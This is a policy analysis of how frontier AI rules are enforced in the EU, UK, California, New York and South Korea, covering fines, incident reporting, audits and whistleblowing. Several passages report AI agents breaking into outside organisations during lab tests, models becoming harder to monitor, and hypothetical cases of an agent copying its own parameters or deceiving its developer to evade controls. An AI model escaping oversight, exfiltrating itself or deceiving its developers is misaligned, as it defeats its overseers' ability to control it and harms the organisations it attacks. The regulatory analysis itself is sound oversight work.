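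Some authorities have adapted their reporting triggers to cover AI. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells firms to report suspicions that arise from the use of generative AI or deepfakes. India's cybersecurity agency lists AI-assisted exploitation among the events that firms must report within six hours.

The hospital has a similar gap. Suppose its doctors notice 30 summaries that list outdated drugs and correct each one before anybody is harmed. None of the AI instruments that Schwab and colleagues examined imposes a binding duty to report a near miss. EU medical-device law does require manufacturers to report incidents that might have led to serious harm, but it applies only if the assistant legally counts as a device. A general chatbot that makes the same mistakes could fall outside both sets of rules.

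Even good incident reports may not reveal a shared cause. If three hospitals report the same fault in products from three vendors, somebody has to notice that all three products use the same model. Schwab and colleagues found no body responsible for combining such reports across developers and sectors in any of the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Financial firms in some countries already have to group their own incidents to find common causes. Regulators could extend this method across firms if vendors recorded which model and version they used.

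### The United Kingdom in late 2026

The UK still relies on its existing regulators. By the end of July 2026, Schwab and colleagues had identified sixteen relevant British instruments. Twelve were guidance or other non-binding texts, two were strategies and two were laws. The competition authority has published a non-binding provision on evaluating foundation models.

If the hospital were in Leeds, the medicines and devices regulator could act against the assistant, and the data protection authority could examine how it handles patient records. Neither regulates the base model itself. The AI Security Institute can tell a developer about a dangerous ability and publish its findings, but it has no enforcement powers. It also focuses on severe risks, so it would probably never test how well the model tracks changes in medication.

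In 2025, as Williams and colleagues note, the British government proposed an offence that deals directly with modifiers. It covers AI models that somebody has optimised to create child sexual abuse material. This narrow form of direct downstream regulation avoids the usual objection about burdens because it would affect hardly any honest companies.

No broader law has followed. The government announced in July 2024 that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, and Williams and colleagues still expected a bill when they wrote. The UK Government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A single regulator would give the hospital one place to report a fault and could compare that report with others from different sectors.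 But it could not make a developer correct the model without a law that covers developers.

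## Supervision and enforcement

The European Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. By early December it had publicly confirmed only requests for information, although it was reportedly preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises the models. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a Commission press release of 31 July, explains who supervises AI systems under the rules on transparency and banned practices. The AI Office covers systems from the same company as the underlying model, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities cover most others. The AI Office therefore supervises both ChatGPT and the model inside it, but for the hospital assistant in the earlier example it supervises only the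 base model.

### From a question to a fine

Suppose a newspaper reports that criminals used Heron, the model in the earlier example, to break into a port operator in Antwerp, and that Heron's safeguards had been failing for weeks. The AI Office wants to know whether the developer has met its duties under Article 55.

The AI Office would probably start with a request for information under Article 91. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, the office can demand the developer's documentation and any additional information it needs to check compliance. It must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The office should already have Heron's safety framework and model report, so it would ask for information missing from them, such as the screening program's records and the dates when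 staff suspended suspicious accounts.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can run its own tests on the model under Article 92. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office must first consult the AI Board. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel.

The value of such a test depends on what the evaluators can access. Under the procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask for access to the source code, the model's parameters and the infrastructure that runs it, including every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Evaluators could therefore test Heron with its refusals switched off. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging of the evaluators' work, so that the developer doesn't learn which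 attacks they tried.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with one in the previous 12 months. A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, which is sensible because few people can test a frontier model well and many of them have worked with the companies that build them.

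The next step is to require changes. The European Commission's *Article 93* page shows that the Commission can request ordinary compliance steps under Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and the representatives of foreign developers, but not under Article 55. To make Heron's developer improve its safeguards, the Commission would need an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. During a structured dialogue with the AI Office, the developer could offer to fix the safeguards and so avoid an order. The Commission can then make the offer binding and close the matter.

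The Commission can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 93 requires only that this be necessary and appropriate. It does not mention a prior evaluation, although removing a model from the market is normally much more severe than repairing it. A court would probably still expect strong evidence.

Under the implementing regulation, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. It can keep a model off the market based on a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence suggests a breach but the Commission has not yet proved one. Article 93 of the Act does not mention interim measures, so a developer might argue in court that the Commission has given itself a power the legislators did not grant.

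The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine under that article as 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any developer with a turnover below €500 million. If Heron's developer had a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €40 million, it would be €15 million, more than a third of a year's turnover.

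The Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently in at least one of these ways:

- It broke the relevant rules of the Act.
- It ignored a request for information, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
- It failed to carry out a measure requested under Article 93.
- It refused access for an evaluation.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* puts the maximum fine for withholding information or access at 1 per cent of turnover, but the official text sets 3 per cent for all four grounds. If the maximum for withholding were lower, a developer might choose to withhold information rather than risk a larger fine for what it would reveal. As Lawfare notes, other EU laws allow higher fines, up to 6 per cent under the Digital Services Act and 4 per cent under data protection law.

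Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine, according to the procedural rules reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts that period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years. Heron's developer could therefore face a fine long after replacing the model.

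A case can also start with a complaint. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build on a model report its developer. The hospital's vendor could use it if the developer refused to explain how the model handles long records. The AI Office doesn't have to open proceedings, but if it opens them because of a complaint, it must hear the vendor before closing them. The vendor may hesitate to complain about a supplier it can't easily replace.

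### Signing the Code or staying out

A developer that follows the Code of Practice can answer many questions by pointing to the measure it followed. In an August 2025 statement carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Commission promised such developers less administrative burden and more legal certainty. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The article does not require a lower fine or specify the size of any reduction, and a company that ignored its commitments might not deserve one.

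The Commission's 2025 guidelines advise developers that have not signed the Code to compare their own measures with it. They also warn that these developers may receive more requests for information and access, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. When the Code appeared, Meta declined to sign it and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Treating signatories differently is reasonable as long as the difference concerns how a company proves compliance. It would become a problem if the AI Office examined signatories less closely because they had signed, since a signature is only a promise. The AI Office has not spared signatories so far, as both companies at the centre of its inquiries, OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed.

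### The first four months

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received information requests. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, which must be too late for at least some of them.

One set of requests concerned safety and security, including independent evaluation of models and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set concerned copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, it went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor joined informal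 talks with the AI Office.

In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents in which AI agents broke into outside organisations during tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews story, the AI Office sent its requests after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. The requests may not have been new, because the topics Virkkunen listed closely match those of August.

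On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She confirmed that the companies had filed incident reports but said the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

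According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asks about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. This matters beyond the past incidents because much of the Code depends on developers being able to observe what their models do.

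The most recent development is an early December Bloomberg report, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not establish a breach, and the Commission could still close the case without a fine.

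### Whether the Act covers a test

The companies have a serious legal argument. The AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the rules would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market.

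The official's answer makes practical sense, because a company in Lyon suffers the same damage whether the agent that attacks it is a product or an experiment. It is less secure as a reading of the law, because effects in Europe do not by themselves put a model on the European market. Article 55 gives the Commission a stronger basis, since it requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, sale or use. But that duty falls on the provider of a model, and a company might argue that it does not yet provide a model that only its own staff have used. The Commission's position would be stronger if the model was already on sale when the company tested it.

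Another approach, according to Bloomberg's sources, is to treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then examine the company's procedures and would not have to show that the agent's attack was itself a breach. The companies may also argue that the Commission can punish only what they did or failed to do from 2 August onwards, because the best-known incidents happened earlier, when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines.

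### Penalties elsewhere

No other jurisdiction compared here allows fines on the EU's scale for breaches of its rules on advanced models.

| Place | Who enforces | Maximum penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The Commission, through the AI Office | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Powers in use since August |
| California | The attorney general, through a civil lawsuit | $1 million per violation | In force since January |
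| New York | The attorney general, alongside a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea | The Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won, roughly $20,000 | Grace period on fines |

California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, when a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, does not report an incident, or breaks its own safety framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical incidents, but they do not face this penalty if they fail to do so. A developer with annual sales of $20 billion takes in $1 million in less than half an hour, so the penalty can deter such a company only if there are many violations, or if the company fears the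 publicity and the loss of customers more than the payment.

Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty. A company whose network was damaged by an AI agent could seek compensation under ordinary law, but it could not enforce SB 53. This protects developers from many lawsuits and makes enforcement depend on the attorney general's priorities. New York's legislature approved penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million, but later amendments cut these to $1 million and $3 million. A developer that sells the same model across the United States may have to answer separate questions about one safety framework in California, New York and Illinois.

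Under South Korea's law, if the ministry suspects that an operator has neglected its safety duties, it can investigate and order the operator to stop or correct the violation. It can fine the operator only if the operator disobeys the order. For the handful of developers that could reach the law's compute threshold, the order to stop matters far more than the fine. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least a year after the law took effect in January 2026, and to investigate during that time only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths. This grace period is useful to a small firm that is still working out whether the law covers it. It is harder to justify for developers that could reach the compute threshold, since they can afford lawyers and their models carry the greatest risks.

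### Reporting an incident

A regulator that cannot monitor every model depends on developers to report incidents. The table compares the deadlines for a first report under the EU Code of Practice and SB 53.

| Rules | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
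| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days | The same |
| EU Code | A person's death | 10 days | The same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The same |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
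| SB 53 | Theft of or tampering with a model's parameters, or loss of control, that causes death or injury | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk | 15 days | The same |
| SB 53 | A model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days | The same |

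The EU deadlines run from the moment the developer learns that its model was involved. Signatories to the Code must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A developer that has not signed the Code must report serious incidents "without undue delay" under Article 55, but has no fixed deadline.

The Code covers much more than SB 53. Suppose an agent breaks into a software company during a test and copies customer records, but nobody is hurt. A signatory would probably have to report this within five days as a serious cybersecurity breach, if the Act applies to tests. Under SB 53, the incident would not count as a loss of control that caused death or injury, and the damage would normally be far below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. The developer would have to report the incident only if the agent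 had also deceived the developer in the way the last row describes. Developers may therefore have had no duty under SB 53 to report several of the incidents that have worried regulators most in 2026.

California's deception trigger has the advantage of not requiring harm to have occurred, which makes it close to a duty to report warning signs. But the developer has to decide whether the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and two honest companies could judge the same behaviour differently.

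Schwab and colleagues report that Gomez and colleagues (2026) compared the two regimes and found gaps in both. Neither regime requires developers to report near misses. If an engineer happens to notice an agent copying its own parameters and stops it in time, the regulator may never find out, and the next engineer may not notice in time. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because these are much more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

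The comparison also found the gap described earlier, in which linked incidents are each too small to require a report. Usually only the developer could connect them, so a workable rule might require it to report once it finds that the same fault caused a certain number of incidents.

The last gap is that developers have no duty to report faster when the damage could be irreversible. The Code mentions irreversibility in its two-day deadline, but only for infrastructure that has already suffered serious disruption. An early warning could matter more if somebody had stolen a model's parameters and was about to publish them than it would for a larger loss that insurance would cover.

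Even with better triggers, a developer could meet every deadline and still report too little because, as Virkkunen remarked, companies may not know what their agents are doing. A duty to report incidents therefore needs a duty to look for them. The Code includes this second duty, while SB 53 mostly leaves it to the developer's own framework.

### Auditors

An outside auditor can compare a developer's claims with its records and run its own tests, but usually someone else has the power to act on the results. Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives the results of outside evaluations in the model report and can follow up with questions or tests. SB 53 does not require an audit, but if an auditor found that a developer had broken its own framework and someone reported the finding, California's attorney general could sue.

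The paper *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes levels of assurance based on how much access auditors have and how much they rely on the company's word. These levels would make audits easier to compare. At present, a company can use the word "audit" for either a two-week test through a public interface or months of work with internal records.

Auditors also need oversight. California's AB 1405, a 2025 bill, proposed a public register for AI auditors to enrol in and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. A register would help a state agency notice repeated complaints about one firm, but it would not by itself show that the firm is competent, give the firm access to a model or let the firm stop a release. An auditor's independence is also at risk when the company it examines chooses and pays it. Financial auditing has long had this problem despite its detailed professional standards, which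 AI auditing has yet to develop.

### Employees

Employees may see what an auditor misses, such as a manager who ignores a bad test result. The AI Office has a confidential reporting tool for people who work with model developers, and it can act on a tip by requesting documents or starting an evaluation. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation, and national courts can enforce that protection. An engineer in San Francisco can also send the AI Office a tip, but European employment protection may not help if their American employer dismisses them.

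SB 53 protects employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. The protection is narrow. It does not obviously cover a salesperson who discovers that the company has misled a customer about a safety test, though California's general whistleblower law may cover that person.

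Whistleblowing works best when employees can recognise a violation. If a framework commits the company only to "appropriate" safeguards, a worried engineer will struggle to show that the company has broken it. Precise commitments therefore help employees, as well as auditors and regulators, hold the company to its framework.

### Government testers

The United States government tests models under agreements with developers. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that CAISI, now called CAISSI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Government evaluators can test models before and after release, including in classified environments. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with fewer safeguards or none.

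This is better access than most outside researchers get, and classified work lets the testers use knowledge about weapons that no company should have. But the number of evaluations does not show how thorough they were, or whether any developer delayed or changed a model as a result. The agreements do not give the centre power to block a release, though it can warn the developer and share findings with other agencies, whose powers come from other laws. A developer that expects an unwelcome result could also decline to renew its agreement.

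Evaluation bodies outside the United States usually lack enforcement powers too. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of those in the twenty jurisdictions they studied could act on their findings. Separating testing from enforcement may encourage developers to share more with testers, but testers then need a reliable way to refer their findings to an authority that can act. In the EU, the AI Office does both, which makes it easier to act on findings but may make companies more guarded.

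### What companies have done with their promises

Most evidence on compliance comes from public documents. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on the promises they made to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models' parameters, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with that score may still have good security. The study is therefore stronger evidence about transparency than about safety. It also shows why voluntary promises are difficult to enforce, since the public cannot tell whether a company that discloses nothing has kept them.

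Ratings of safety frameworks are similarly low. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 per cent, and a company that combined the best parts of all twelve would have scored only 52 per cent. The criteria are demanding and partly a matter of judgement, so the exact scores matter less than the finding that companies could improve a great deal by adopting one another's practices. In the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, no company received an overall grade above C+. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, though it publishes its criteria and uses outside experts as graders.

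Both ratings measure what companies wrote or disclosed, which may differ from what they do. A company can follow a modest framework carefully or ignore an excellent one when a rival releases a better model.

The EU's August requests offer some evidence about whether companies comply with binding duties. More than 30 companies had apparently not published the required summary of their training content, a year after that duty began to apply to new models. Some may have had only older models, which have until August 2027, and others may dispute that the law covers them. But publishing a summary is among the easiest duties in the Act to fulfil and to check. If dozens of companies miss it, regulators should not assume that companies meet harder duties when nobody can see whether they do.

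The first public dispute over California's SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had a "High" cyber rating, and the group argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. The allegation does not prove a violation, but outsiders were able to compare a published promise with a release, which is how the law is supposed to work. Vague wording can easily make it unclear whether a developer has kept such a promise.

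There is little official evidence from SB 53's first year. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general do not have to publish anonymised annual summaries of incident and whistleblower reports until 2027. A small number of reports would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that little went wrong, that the reporting triggers were too narrow or that companies did not report what they should have.

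### Self-declaration and scarce staff

Critics of the EU system argue that it relies too much on what developers declare about themselves. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify developers' claims about matters such as compute use and test results. They also urge the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market.

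The criticism is largely correct, because a developer estimates its own compute, chooses its risk tiers, runs most of the tests and decides whether an event was serious enough to report. At each step, it can make a convenient choice without obviously lying. The AI Office's best answer is its power under Article 92 to demand access to models, but that power provides little reassurance if the office never uses it.

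Staffing is likely to limit enforcement. In 2025 the AI Office had a little over 125 employees, who also worked on research, innovation and the adoption of AI. The scientific panel can only advise the office. A few dozen specialists may have to read reports from the most advanced developers, assess replies from more than 30 companies and prepare cases that can withstand a challenge from some of the world's richest firms. Outside evaluators can help, but the AI Office needs enough expertise of its own to judge their work.

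The AI Office still has good reasons to begin with requests for information. A fine based on a weak test or a doubtful reading of the research exemption could fail in court, and the judgment might limit the AI Office for years. Requests for information take little effort, can cover many companies at once and provide evidence for later steps. Developers also need time to learn what the AI Office regards as adequate, because no harmonised standard yet defines it. Bloomberg notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so the first case against one will also face political scrutiny.

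These reasons apply to fines much more than to verification. If the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model without accusing the developer of anything, and it would learn whether its own procedures for access and security work. Waiting also does more harm in AI than in most regulated industries. If a case takes three years, the model will probably be obsolete before the Commission decides, and the developer will have released several more capable ones.

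At first, the Commission could ask most companies only for documents and assign its limited technical staff to independent tests of the few models that pose the greatest risk, beginning with those whose developers have reported serious incidents. Companies could then expect that the Commission might discover a false or careless declaration, even while fines remained rare.
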